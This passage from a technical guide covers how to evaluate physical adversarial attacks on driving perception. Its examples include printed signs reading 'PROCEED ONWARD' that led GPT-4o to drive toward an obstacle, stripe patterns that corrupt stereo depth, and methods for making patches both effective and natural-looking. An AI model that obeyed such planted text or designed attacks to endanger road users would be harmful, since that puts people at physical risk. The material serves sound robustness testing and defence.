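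Burbano and colleagues then tested printed signs on a small robotic car that should have stopped because another vehicle blocked its path. With a sign on the vehicle in front, GPT-4o's output was to proceed in 87.8% of cases, up from 4.3%. In one example, the output identified both the vehicle and the risk of collision, but treated the words "PROCEED ONWARD" as a sign that moving forward was safe. This failure would not have lowered average precision, because the model had recognised the obstacle correctly. Catching it requires checking the decision as well as the detections.

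A patch-only test would also use the wrong search, because wording contributed more than appearance in most of Burbano and colleagues' experiments, although appearance could decide whether an attack worked. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) describes one scene in which "Proceed" failed in black on neon green but worked in yellow on a darker green. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, which complicates the specification's bystander entry, because everyone can see the sign but some people nearby may not be able to read it.

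Ismail adds that the attack does not necessarily endanger existing autonomous vehicles yet. A system that uses a language model for planning needs this test, repeated whenever the manufacturer changes the model. The test can be left out for a system with a conventional detector and no language model, because such a system can't follow a written order.

### Stripes that disturb depth

A car may also detect an object correctly and misjudge how far away it is. Stereo systems estimate distance with two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two images, and a distant one in almost the same position. If $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ the distance between the cameras and $d$ the shift in pixels, the distance to the object is

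$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

To find $d$, the system looks for the point in one image that best matches a point in the other. Regular stripes produce several equally good matches. If $f$ is 1,000 pixels and $B$ is 0.3 metres, a van 10 metres away has a shift of 30 pixels. If stripes on its back repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels match just as well, giving distances of 15 and 7.5 metres.

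The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes experiments on this weakness by Sara Rampazzi's team and two Japanese universities. When they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, an autonomous car's perception system placed part of that vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The same weakness appeared in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The September announcement shows that the attack is possible but gives no success rates.

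*DepthVanish* (2025) reports that a small pattern can mislead depth estimation, but not every small pattern does. When the researchers repeated a texture within a patch 7 metres from the cameras, the system estimated 7.1 metres. The attack became much stronger when they left regular gaps between the repeated textures, so a tester who tries one striped card and sees no effect has not ruled out the problem. Tests also need to cover larger surfaces. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale* (Zhao, Huai and colleagues, 2026) presents a physical attack that blends its target into the background of the depth estimate, which a test with a small sticker would not reproduce.

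Rampazzi points out that these errors can happen without an attacker, since fences and other regularly spaced objects produce the same ambiguity. A tester can therefore run an inexpensive first test before designing any pattern, by driving past railings, shutters and striped barriers at tape-measured distances and comparing those distances with the system's estimates.

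## Measuring how visible and how natural an attack is

An attack can escape attention if it has low visibility, meaning people can't tell that something has changed, or high naturalness, meaning people who look at the result accept it as ordinary. Flowers painted on a van's doors are easy to see but look natural, while faint speckle across a photograph may be nearly invisible but look wrong to anyone who spots it. The false stop sign specified in the previous section is a 60-centimetre poster that every passer-by can see, so its tester needs to measure naturalness. Visibility matters more for an altered lung scan, because a radiologist who notices any editing will distrust the file.

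### Four measures of visible change

The usual measures of visibility compare the attacked image with the original. Besides $L_\infty$, the largest single change, evaluators often use the $L_2$ norm, which squares every change $\delta_i$, adds the squares and takes the square root:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The two norms can disagree about which of two changes is smaller, even in a grey image of 10 × 10 pixels:

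| Change | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel changes by 4 | 4 | $\sqrt{100 \times 4^2} = 40$ |
| One pixel changes by 30 | 30 | 30 |

Neither norm takes account of how the changes are arranged. The structural similarity index (SSIM) does, by comparing small windows of the two images. For a window $a$ of the original and the matching window $b$ of the attacked image,

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

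where $\mu$ is a window's mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance of the two windows, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that keep the fraction stable. The software averages the result over all windows. Identical images score 1, and lower scores mean larger differences.

Suppose the 10 × 10 image has a mean of 100 and a variance of 100. Brightening every pixel by 4 gives an SSIM of 0.999. Raising half of the pixels by 4 and lowering the rest by 4, in a speckle unrelated to the picture, gives 0.94. Both changes have an $L_\infty$ norm of 4 and an $L_2$ norm of 40, but only the speckle disturbs the pattern.

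LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) uses a neural network trained on another task, usually image classification. The software runs both images through the network and records the activations at several layers. At each position it scales the activations to unit length, takes the difference between the two images, weights it and squares it. It then averages over positions and adds up the layers:

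$$\text{LPIPS}(x,x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{i,j} \big\| w_l \odot (\hat f^{\,l}_{ij} - \hat f'^{\,l}_{ij}) \big\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat f^{\,l}_{ij}$ and $\hat f'^{\,l}_{ij}$ are the scaled activations of the two images at position $(i,j)$ of layer $l$, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width. The weights $w_l$ come from human judgements. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean larger differences.

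Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, tested this approach by showing people a small piece of a photograph and two distorted versions, and asking which version was closer to the original. Even before the researchers fitted the weights, three networks matched people's choices 67.0% to 68.9% of the time, compared with 63.2% for $L_2$ and 63.1% for SSIM. People matched one another 73.9% of the time. LPIPS therefore has a modest lead, but the researchers measured it on distortions such as blur, noise and compression, and on the output of image-processing software, none of which was designed to fool a model.

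### The CEA List benchmark

Winter and colleagues, at the French research institute CEA List, computed all four measures for four recent attacks. CAA and EBAD make a detector mislabel objects. PhantomSponges adds one fixed pattern to every image to create phantom boxes. OSFD distorts the internal features that a detector relies on, so objects may vanish, appear or change label. The researchers ran seven detectors trained on COCO (YOLOv3, YOLOX, Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN, FCOS, DETR and DINO) on test photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007.

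The benchmark leaves out physical attacks because nobody can standardise print quality, lighting and camera angle digitally. It also leaves out patches because they are visible by design. A patch is limited by its size, its shape and how well it suits the scene. A norm does not measure these, so the benchmark covers visibility but not naturalness.

| Attack | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
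| EBAD, limit 10 | 10 | 4,224 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| CAA, limit 10 | 43.5 | 4,797 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| OSFD, made on YOLOv3 | 7 | 8,256 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| PhantomSponges | 90 | 9,746 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| CAA, limit 30 | 56.1 | 9,464 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| EBAD, limit 30 | 30 | 12,339 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| EBAD, limit 50 | 50 | 20,282 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

The $L_\infty$ norm is not a reliable measure of how visible an attack is. OSFD has the lowest norm, 7.0, but its LPIPS (0.19 in the paper's text, 0.20 in its appendix) is nearly twice that of EBAD at a limit of 10, and Winter and colleagues could see that OSFD was not the subtlest attack. The stated limits are no more reliable. CAA's limit of 10 applies to each step of its search, so the finished images differ from the originals by 43.5 on average.

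The OSFD comparison is flawed, however. OSFD resizes images while attacking them, and Winter and colleagues measured $L_\infty$ at that size but returned the images to their original size for the other three measures. PASCAL VOC photographs are at most 500 pixels on a side, and changing every value in a 500 × 500 colour image by 7 gives an $L_2$ norm of only about 6,060. The reported 8,256 must therefore include differences caused by the resizing, and the LPIPS score probably does too. Evaluators should compute every measure on the same pair of images, at the size the detector receives.

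An attack's LPIPS score also varies widely between photographs. CAA at a limit of 30 has a mean LPIPS of 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.13. Winter and colleagues had the impression that people can hardly see changes below about 0.2 and that artefacts are visible above 0.3, though they did not test this on participants. If they are right, the same attack at the same setting is hard to see in some photographs and obvious in others. An attacker who can choose the photograph will choose one that hides the change, so evaluators should report the spread as well as the mean.

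### Separating lost boxes from wrong labels

A fall in mAP doesn't reveal whether an attack disrupted the boxes or the labels, so Winter and colleagues added two detection metrics. Localisation AP merges all classes into one before computing AP, so a correct box counts whatever its label. The classification success ratio (CSR) takes the most confident box that overlaps each true object well enough, here at an IoU above 0.5, and checks its label:

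$$\text{CSR} = \frac{\text{objects found with the correct label}}{\text{all true objects}}$$

If an attack leaves boxes on all ten pedestrians in a scene but changes four of the labels to "dog", localisation AP stays the same and CSR falls from 1 to 0.6. Hiding four of the pedestrians would also lower CSR to 0.6, although Winter and colleagues describe it as independent of localisation failures. An evaluator can isolate labelling errors by dividing by the number of objects found rather than the number in the scene. CSR also ignores false boxes, which localisation AP counts.

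The table gives the percentage fall in each metric relative to unattacked images, with localisation AP first and CSR second.

| Attack | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, limit 30 | 52.1 / 67.8 | 59.7 / 80.7 | 2.8 / 2.3 |
| EBAD, limit 30, aimed at YOLOv3 | 19.5 / 51.0 | 21.3 / 52.9 | 3.6 / 2.8 |
| OSFD, made on YOLOv3 | 93.5 / 70.2 | 95.2 / 66.0 | 29.9 / 12.4 |
| OSFD, made on Mask R-CNN | 60.2 / 55.9 | 91.5 / 65.9 | 43.4 / 18.5 |
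| PhantomSponges | 10.1 / 11.4 | 11.4 / 10.0 | 1.7 / 0.9 |

EBAD halves CSR on the two older detectors but lowers localisation AP by only a fifth, as expected of a mislabelling attack. Attacks other than OSFD barely affect DINO, a detector built on transformers (networks that learn which parts of an image to relate to one another). Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors.

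That does not make DINO secure, because the study generated no attacks using DINO itself. The size of the effect also depended on the substitute model used to generate the attack. OSFD lowered DINO's mAP by 15.4% when generated using Faster R-CNN, 27.3% using YOLOv3 and 40.2% using Mask R-CNN, which in this study extracted image features with the same type of transformer as DINO. A tester whose product uses a transformer should also generate attacks using a transformer.

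Attacks that are too visible to pass unnoticed can still be useful for adversarial training. Winter and colleagues fine-tuned YOLOv3 on different sets of attacked images and measured its mAP:

| Fine-tuned on | No attack | OSFD | EBAD, limit 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattacked images | 75.8% | 8.3% | 28.1% |
| OSFD | 73.5% | 69.1% | 53.5% |
| EBAD, limit 50 | 68.7% | 49.4% | 66.0% |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0% | 68.9% | 64.8% |

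The mixture kept nearly all the protection of each single-attack set but lowered clean performance by 2.8 points. It also raised mAP from 17.1% to 69.6% against CAA at a limit of 30, which was not in the mixture. None of these attacks was a patch, so the experiment doesn't show whether the mixture helps against stickers.

### What makes a painted car look natural

Papers often claim that an attack looks natural with little evidence. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, surveyed 48 physical attacks and found 20 papers that described their attack as natural or stealthy. Eleven of the 20 had no experiment to support the description, and only five had asked people to judge the attack. According to *Supplementary Materials for Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World* (2023),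 some researchers asked for a yes or no, some for a score from 1 to 10 and some for a ranking of patches.

Li and colleagues built the physical attack naturalness (PAN) dataset to compare the naturalness of different attacks on one scale. It contains 2,688 pictures of cars from the driving simulator CARLA. Each car has one of five attack patterns, harmless paintwork or nothing unusual, and the pictures vary in background, light, viewing angle and distance (5, 8 or 10 metres). The researchers recruited 126 people, with an average age of 22, on a university campus and sat them about 70 centimetres from a 16-inch screen. Participants looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds while a device tracked their eyes, then rated its naturalness from 1 to 5. Each person rated 320 pictures, and each picture received at least ten ratings.

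Unaltered cars averaged 3.93 for naturalness, much higher than the 2.77 for MeshAdv, the most natural attack. Simulated cars do not look perfectly natural even without an attack, so MeshAdv's score is hard to interpret without the score for unaltered cars.

Changing the viewing conditions alone raised naturalness ratings by up to 34.7%. Attacks looked more natural from farther away and in brighter light. The viewing angle also mattered, but whether the scene was a crossroads or a car park made no significant difference. The picture the attacker worked into the pattern had a smaller effect. Replacing a bird, a Pikachu or a smiley face with a cat, the most natural of the pictures tested, raised the ratings of three attacks by 5% to 8%.

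Viewing conditions could also change which attack looked more natural. UPC looked more natural than AdvCam overall, but less natural at 10 metres. A researcher who photographs both attacks from only one spot can therefore rank either one first, depending on the spot.

Participants gave lower ratings when their gaze was more concentrated or stayed more on the car. This is a correlation, and strange patterns may simply attract the eye. DAS, an attack designed to avoid human attention, produced no distinctive gaze pattern.

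The measures of visibility predicted these ratings poorly. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking as people's and 0 means no relationship, SSIM scored 0.46 and LPIPS 0.11. On 504 photographs of real scenes, SSIM fell to 0.36 and LPIPS to −0.27. Both measures also need a matching picture without the attack, which is hard to get outdoors because the light and the camera position change. Li and colleagues trained a model on the ratings and gaze data, and it scored 0.75 in the simulator but only 0.43 on the photographs. A tester may be able to use it to discard the worst designs, but not to replace participants.

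### Later studies with people

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) is a larger and statistically stricter study of visibility. It tested six attacks on an image classifier, three that recolour photographs and three that use diffusion models. Each of 346 participants rated 50 untouched and 50 attacked photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The researchers had decided to count attacked and untouched photographs as equivalent if their average ratings were within 0.2 points of each other, and all six attacks missed that threshold by a wide margin. Photographs altered by AdvPP, the most convincing attack, averaged −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the untouched photographs shown alongside them.

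AdvPP fooled the classifier only 8% of the time. NCF fooled it 92% of the time but had the least convincing average score, −1.69. The classifier had undergone adversarial training, so the attacks may have needed larger changes than they would against an ordinary model. The results still show why papers should report success and human ratings for the same images. Otherwise, the success rate could come from a strong setting and the illustrations from a subtle one.

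Untouched photographs scored between 0.92 and 1.03 when participants saw them alongside the four cruder attacks, but 0.59 alongside AdvPP and 0.72 alongside ACA, another diffusion attack. Participants who could not easily spot the altered photographs began to doubt the real ones. The gap between the scores of attacked and untouched photographs is therefore a better measure than the attacked photographs' score alone.

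Automatic measures did badly here too. The Fréchet distance, which compares whole sets of images and underlies the common FID score, ranked NCF best. Even the most reliable of 15 image-by-image measures rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with the human ratings. The researchers also gave the images to GPT-4o, which rated 95% of NCF's images as modified but only 29% of AdvPP's. This cost about $5 per attack, compared with £215 for a human study. Such a model is useful for rejecting crude attacks, but it can't establish that a subtle one would pass a human study.

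How a study presents an attack can decide the result. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with machine-learning backgrounds compared clean and attacked images side by side. They picked out the attacked image 4.2% of the time for the paper's own patches and 94.5% of the time for those of an older method. This is a demanding test of visibility, because a passer-by has no original to compare against. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) instead tested naturalness. Its 32 participants rated the realism of traffic signs without knowing which method had produced each picture, and signs with simulated damage scored close to real ones. A scratched sign could easily pass this test because scratches are realistic, even if people would notice them next to a clean original.

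Participants in most of these studies knew to look for something odd, but drivers don't. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) avoided this problem by telling 60 people that a set of simulated driving videos was about weather and revealing the real purpose only afterwards. It excluded anyone who had known the purpose beforehand. But people who notice a strange shadow may also be more likely to guess the purpose, so testers who copy this design should report results with and without the excluded participants.

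Researchers can also ask people what they would do. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) reports that 80% of participants in a driver-assistance study would have taken over the car after seeing a physical patch. That figure is easier to use in a safety assessment than an average naturalness score, although people may be more likely to intervene in a study than on a familiar commute.

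### A protocol for a rating study

The following design suits a sticker or poster on a street.

**Controls.** The study needs both unaltered signs and signs with ordinary flaws, such as graffiti, fading or a harmless sticker of the same size. Without the flawed signs, a tester can't tell whether people object to the attack's pattern or to any sticker at all. Each participant should see only one version of each scene, in random order. Attacked signs should be a small minority, perhaps one in ten, because an even mix like the one Fazlija and colleagues used makes people suspicious. The study also needs a few attention checks. Fazlija and colleagues used six, which were either grossly distorted pictures or pictures containing a written instruction, and excluded anyone who failed two.

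A car at 50 km/h takes 1.8 seconds to go from 30 metres to 5 metres from a poster, so showing one group of participants the picture for two seconds approximates a driver's view. Pedestrians can look for as long as they like, so a second group should have no time limit.

**Distance.** A tester can simulate distance on a screen by changing the size of the object. A 60-centimetre poster seen from 30 metres away fills the same visual angle as a 1.4-centimetre image on a screen 70 centimetres from the viewer. For the same poster at 5 metres, the image should be 8.4 centimetres. Because the PAN rankings changed with distance and angle, the tester should use several distances and angles, in daylight and at night.

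The first question to participants should be open: "What do you see?" The answers show how many people take the poster for a real stop sign. Participants should then rate from 1 to 5 how likely such an object would be on an ordinary street, and then say whether they would do anything about it, such as report it. The rating can't replace the open question. In the study by Ma and colleagues, 63% of participants found the generated signs with the word "STOP" realistic, although most took them for real stop signs. Participants shouldn't be asked whether the picture "has been modified", because a photograph of a real sticker is an unmodified photograph.

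Testers should ask that question about digital noise attacks at several strengths. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes such a study, in which 330 people each judged 50 images, with $L_\infty$ limits on the noise ranging from 1 to 8 on the 0–255 scale.

An average rating can hide disagreement, since an average of 3 may mean that everyone chose 3 or that half chose 1 and half chose 5. The report should give the full spread of ratings for each image and the share of people who chose 1 or 2. A mixed-effects model can adjust the comparison with controls for strict and lenient raters and for scenes that look odd even without an attack.

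To show that an attack looks natural, the tester should decide in advance how large a gap in ratings would be negligible, then claim equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that margin. Finding no significant difference is not enough, since the study may be too small to detect one. If the margin is 0.2 points and the measured gap is 0.1, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.3, the result is inconclusive because the interval extends beyond the margin. The 0.2 margin came from the variation in Fazlija and colleagues' ratings of untouched photographs, so a study of street signs should derive its own from a pilot.

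The minority who find the object suspicious matter especially, because one report may be enough to get a sticker removed. If each passer-by independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report from 100 people is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. A sticker that 98% of people ignore may therefore last months on a quiet road but only a day on a busy street.

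## Placing attacks in realistic driving scenes

Testers can place an attack in a driving scene by rendering a patch onto real photographs, building the whole scene in a simulator, or printing the patch and filming it. The choice of method can change the measured success rate by tens of percentage points.

| Method | What the tester controls | Cost | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendering onto photographs | The patch's design, size and position; the photograph fixes everything else | Hours on one graphics card, once someone has annotated the photographs | Lighting is approximate, printing errors are missing, and the camera can't move |
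| Simulation | Nearly everything, including weather, sun and camera position | Building the scenes and objects, then computing time | Detectors may behave differently on simulated images |
| Printing and filming | The patch and the site, but the light and weather only in part | Staff time, a safe site and waiting for the right weather | Samples are small, and conditions drift between one attack and the next |

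*Dynamic Deception* (2026) uses a simulator to study pedestrians in patterned T-shirts because a physical test would be costly and could endanger the pedestrians.

### Rendering a patch onto a real sign

*REAP* (Hingun, Li and colleagues, 2022; revised version published at the ICCV conference in 2023) is a benchmark built from 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 street photographs. For each sign, it includes the settings needed to make a digital patch look as if it had been on the sign when the photograph was taken.

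The first settings describe the sign's shape. Software traces the sign's outline, fits an ellipse or a polygon to it, and checks the result against the sign type predicted by a classifier. It then picks four reference points, such as corners. Their eight coordinates are exactly enough to determine a perspective transformation, which describes how a flat square looks on a tilted surface. A triangular sign has only three points, so the software uses a simpler transformation that keeps parallel lines parallel. The researchers checked every annotation by hand.

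The lighting settings are two numbers per sign, a contrast $\alpha$ and a brightness $\beta$:

$$P_{\text{relit}} = \alpha P + \beta$$

In the published version, $\beta$ is the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values, and $\alpha$ is the gap between the 20th and 80th percentiles. Suppose these percentiles are 0.15 and 0.55 on a sign in shade, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Then $\alpha$ is 0.40 and $\beta$ is 0.15, so white parts of the patch become a mid-grey of 0.55 and black parts rise to 0.15. The software then warps the relit patch and its mask to fit the sign, which gives $\tilde{P}$ and $\tilde{M}$, and puts them into the earlier patch formula, written here in a shorter form:

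$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \tilde{M} \odot (\tilde{P} - x)$$

Every step is differentiable, so a white-box attacker can run the pixel-by-pixel search through the rendering as well as the detector, and allow for the scene while designing the patch. On the shaded sign, a change of 0.1 in the patch changes the photograph by only 0.04, and the attacker can compensate with stronger contrasts. If the rendering were not differentiable, a tester would probably design the patch on a simpler image and paste it into the scene afterwards. A low success rate might then come from the mismatch between that image and the scene, not from the detector's strength. Differentiable rendering also lets developers use such patches in adversarial training.

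To check how realistic the rendering was, the researchers photographed 11 signs in four scenes each, with and without a printed patch, and compared the real patches with rendered ones. The full perspective warp placed the corners more accurately than simpler methods did. The relit pixels had a root-mean-square error of 0.11, or about 28 levels on the 0–255 scale. A bold patch probably still works despite an error of that size, but a faint printed pattern might not, so this kind of rendering is a poor test of faint patterns.

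The formula still can't reproduce a shadow that falls across half a sign, because it uses only two numbers per sign. It also has no term for blur, so a patch on a blurred sign stays too sharp. The benchmark assumes one standard American size for each type of sign, although the photographs come from around the world and American stop signs alone range from 24 to 48 inches. If the real sign is smaller than assumed, the rendered patch covers too little of it and the test understates the attack's effect.

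### Checking REAP's headline figures

The published paper's conclusions are more reassuring than its tables support. It concludes that clearly visible patches fooled an undefended model on less than 28% of signs and a model defended by adversarial training on only 1%, and that this training lowered mAP on clean images by about 5 points.

Hingun and colleagues tested three detectors on two versions of the benchmark. REAP has 100 sign classes, and REAP-S sorts the signs into 11 groups by shape and size. An attack succeeds if the detector finds the sign without the patch but misses or mislabels it with the patch. The table gives success rates on REAP-S, first for the ordinary detector and then for the adversarially trained one.

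| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | 39.2% / 5.1% | 38.9% / 12.7% | 28.0% / 0.1% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 56.1% / 23.5% | 52.8% / 34.7% | 38.4% / 0.1% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 82.0% / 53.6% | 86.1% / 64.3% | 83.5% / 4.3% |

The 28% figure matches only DINO with the smallest patch, and only the trained DINO stays near 1%. With the largest patches, attacks still succeed against the other two trained detectors more than half the time. In the 100-class results, adversarial training raised clean mAP slightly for Faster R-CNN (72.9% to 73.3%) and YOLOF (54.8% to 55.0%) and by 6 points for DINO, so the 5-point drop does not appear there.

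Oddly, the trained DINO also missed or mislabelled 9.4% of signs without a patch on the 100-class version, but only 1.8% with a small one. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to some of the patches. It may have learned to associate patches with signs, in which case a patch on a bare wall might make it detect a sign that isn't there. A tester who sees a detector improve under attack should try patches on surfaces without signs before crediting the defence.

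Attack success varies widely between signs, which an average does not show. The smallest patch fooled the ordinary Faster R-CNN on 89.1% of small diamond signs (which the benchmark assumes are 60 centimetres across) but only 6.1% of large ones (91.5 centimetres). The average also depends on how classes are weighted. In the 2022 preprint, the smallest patch fooled YOLOv5 on 44.4% of signs when every class had equal weight, but on 24.9% when classes were weighted by their number of signs. Round signs, which made up over half of the data, were harder to attack than average.

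REAP's most durable result is that the cruder tests used in many earlier papers can make attacks look much more effective than they are on real signs. When the researchers pasted a clean drawing of each sign onto random backgrounds and attacked that, the smallest patch succeeded 73.1% of the time on Faster R-CNN, compared with 39.2% on real signs. On the adversarially trained YOLOF, the figures were 73.4% and 12.7%, so the drawings would have made a useful defence look nearly worthless. Lighting explains part of the gap, since success on real signs rose by 14 points on Faster R-CNN and 23 on YOLOF when the researchers left out the relighting.

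The success rates are dated because they come from two attacks published in 2018, RP2 and DPatch. On REAP, designing a separate patch for each photograph, instead of one for each type of sign, raised success against the trained Faster R-CNN from 5.1% to 16.0%. No real attacker could know each photograph in advance, but the result shows that stronger attacks are possible.

Newer attacks are stronger on other tests. AdvAD, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2026, lowered mAP more than three earlier attacks, including AdvPatch. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) confined its patches to the edge of a traffic sign and fooled several models over 80% of the time in digital tests, though these were classifiers rather than detectors and the attacker had full access to them. Neither result can be compared with REAP's 28%, but both are reasons not to quote that figure as the current risk. A tester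 can reuse REAP's photographs and rendering with a recent attack and the detector in question. This takes little computing, since a full evaluation took about five hours or less on one 2017-era graphics card.

### Simulating the scene

A photograph fixes the weather and the camera position, while a simulator lets the tester change one condition and hold the rest still. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, used the driving simulator CARLA to compare 23 attacks on 48 detectors. Each attack in the main comparison appears in 7,200 images:

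$$3 \text{ objects} \times 10 \text{ weathers} \times 5 \text{ distances} \times 8 \text{ directions} \times 2 \text{ elevations} \times 3 \text{ places} = 7{,}200$$

Every attack appears in the same positions, shadows and weather, which is almost impossible to arrange outdoors. Any difference in how well two patterns work therefore comes from the patterns themselves.

Attacks on vehicles lowered the detectors' average recall by up to 50%, and attacks on pedestrians by less than 20%. Lian and colleagues think this is partly because the stronger vehicle attacks cover the bodywork and account for three dimensions, whereas most pedestrian attacks are flat patches that work from a limited range of views. Some pedestrian patterns even made detectors find the person more often.

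As a control, Lian and colleagues also covered vehicles in a random, unoptimised texture. Testers should consider this control before attributing these figures to how the attacks were optimised. The table compares the random texture's effect on recall with that of ACTIVE, one of the strongest vehicle attacks.

| Detector | No attack | Random texture | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 84.6% | 47.9% | 26.8% |
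| ATSS | 97.3% | 80.8% | 51.8% |
| YOLOv8 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 90.3% |

PADetBench defines attack success as the relative fall in the detector's score. ACTIVE lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 68%, but the random texture lowered it by 43%. Five of the eight optimised vehicle textures lowered the score less than the random one did.

Recent detectors, including YOLOv5 to YOLOv8 and RTMDet, mostly resisted the attacks, though recall slightly overstates their resistance because it ignores false detections. YOLOv8's AP at 0.5 fell from 92.9% to 76.1% under ACTIVE, but the random texture lowered it almost as much, to 79.1%. More importantly, the benchmark reuses finished patterns from earlier papers, designed for other, often older, models. For most of the 48 detectors, it therefore tests whether attacks transfer from other models, so it doesn't show how well YOLOv8 would resist a texture designed for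 YOLOv8.

Many attacks also did worse here than in the papers that introduced them, apparently because they had first been tested in easier conditions. When Lian and colleagues removed rain, snow, fog, night and long distances, several attacks became more effective against YOLOv7.

Differences between simulated and real images make these results harder to interpret. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that publicly available YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 models performed worse on CARLA's images because these differ from real ones. A detector that barely recognises a simulated car may miss it when it has any unusual paint job. This could explain part of the random texture's effect on Faster R-CNN, though the same paint on a real car might also confuse the detector. Tests without an attack show how well a detector recognises simulated cars,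 but not whether the simulation exaggerates the attack's effect.

PADetBench invites readers to tell simulated pictures from real ones and suggests that this is hard. That is weak evidence that the pictures are realistic enough for testing detectors, which can respond to details that people overlook. Tools such as *CARLA2Real* (2024) aim to make CARLA's images look more like photographs, but testers who use them have to check that the attack's pattern stays intact.

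The simulator can also make an attack look stronger than it would be in print, because it reproduces the attack's colours without a printer's errors. Some simulator tests composite the patch onto the image digitally instead of rendering it as part of the scene. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports that testers did this with CARLA images in an evaluation for GARD, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. In the paper's own tests, the simulator drew the patches. A report should state which method it used, because compositing gives up much of the control over light and perspective that justifies using a simulator.

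### Printing the patch and photographing it

Printing and filming an attack tests it with real ink, light and lenses. For *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) designed 60 patches to make detectors report one of ten objects, such as an apple, a person or a suitcase. They made one round and one square patch per object for each of three detectors. They printed the patches 10 inches across on stiff matte paper and gave them to 20 volunteers, who took 1,011 photographs of them in public places with their phones.

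The researchers also pasted the same patches into stored images. The table shows how often each patch worked on the detector it was made for. A detection of any object counts if it overlaps the patch, has a confidence above 0.3 and is no more than twice the patch's size.

| Detector | Intended object, digital | Intended object, photographed | Any object, digital | Any object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
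| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Printing and cameras don't explain the whole drop, because the photographed patches were also much smaller in the frame. They typically filled about 2% of the picture, whereas the digital ones filled 5% to 25%. Among patches that filled less than 10%, those made for Faster R-CNN produced the intended object in 7% of digital images and 15% of photographs, but detections of any object fell from 80% to 41%. So size explains much of the loss for the intended object. The rest may come from printing, camera noise or the photographed patches being smaller even within this group. To separate these causes, a tester should paste the digital patch into each filmed scene at the same size as the printed one.

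Viewing angle had a modest effect where there were enough photographs to measure it. Patches made for Faster R-CNN produced the intended object in 21% of photographs taken nearly head-on and 16% of those taken at up to 45°. They never did at steeper angles, but there were only nine such photographs. Volunteers rarely choose steep angles on their own, so testers who need them have to assign them.

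APRICOT also lacks photographs of plain or harmlessly coloured card in the same places. Detectors often reported square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts, and they might do the same with harmless card of those shapes. Figures for detections of the intended object are therefore better evidence of an attack than figures for detections of any object. The photographs are still useful for testing defences that look for patches, and *Segment and Complete* (2021) added outlines of each patch for this purpose. They can't show how well a new detector resists an attack made for it, because the patches in the photographs can't be redesigned.

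### Expectation over transformation

An attack designed for one image often stops working when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the standard remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker chooses a range of conditions $T$, such as angles, sizes and lighting, and looks for the design that works best on average over that range:

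$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log p\big(y' \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda\, d\big(t(x'), t(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the original picture or surface pattern, $x'$ is the altered one, $t$ is a random set of conditions, and $p$ is the model's probability for the attacker's chosen label $y'$. The second term penalises visible differences $d$, with weight $\lambda$. For a patch on a detector, Braunegg and colleagues drop the penalty and average over background photographs as well, as the image-generator searches described earlier do. Nobody can calculate the average exactly, so at each step the software draws a batch of random conditions, averages their losses and adjusts the design.

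Suppose one patch has a 95% chance of working head-on but only a 10% chance at 30° or at long range, while another has a 60% chance in each of the three cases. A search that used only the head-on view would choose the first patch, and EOT would choose the second.

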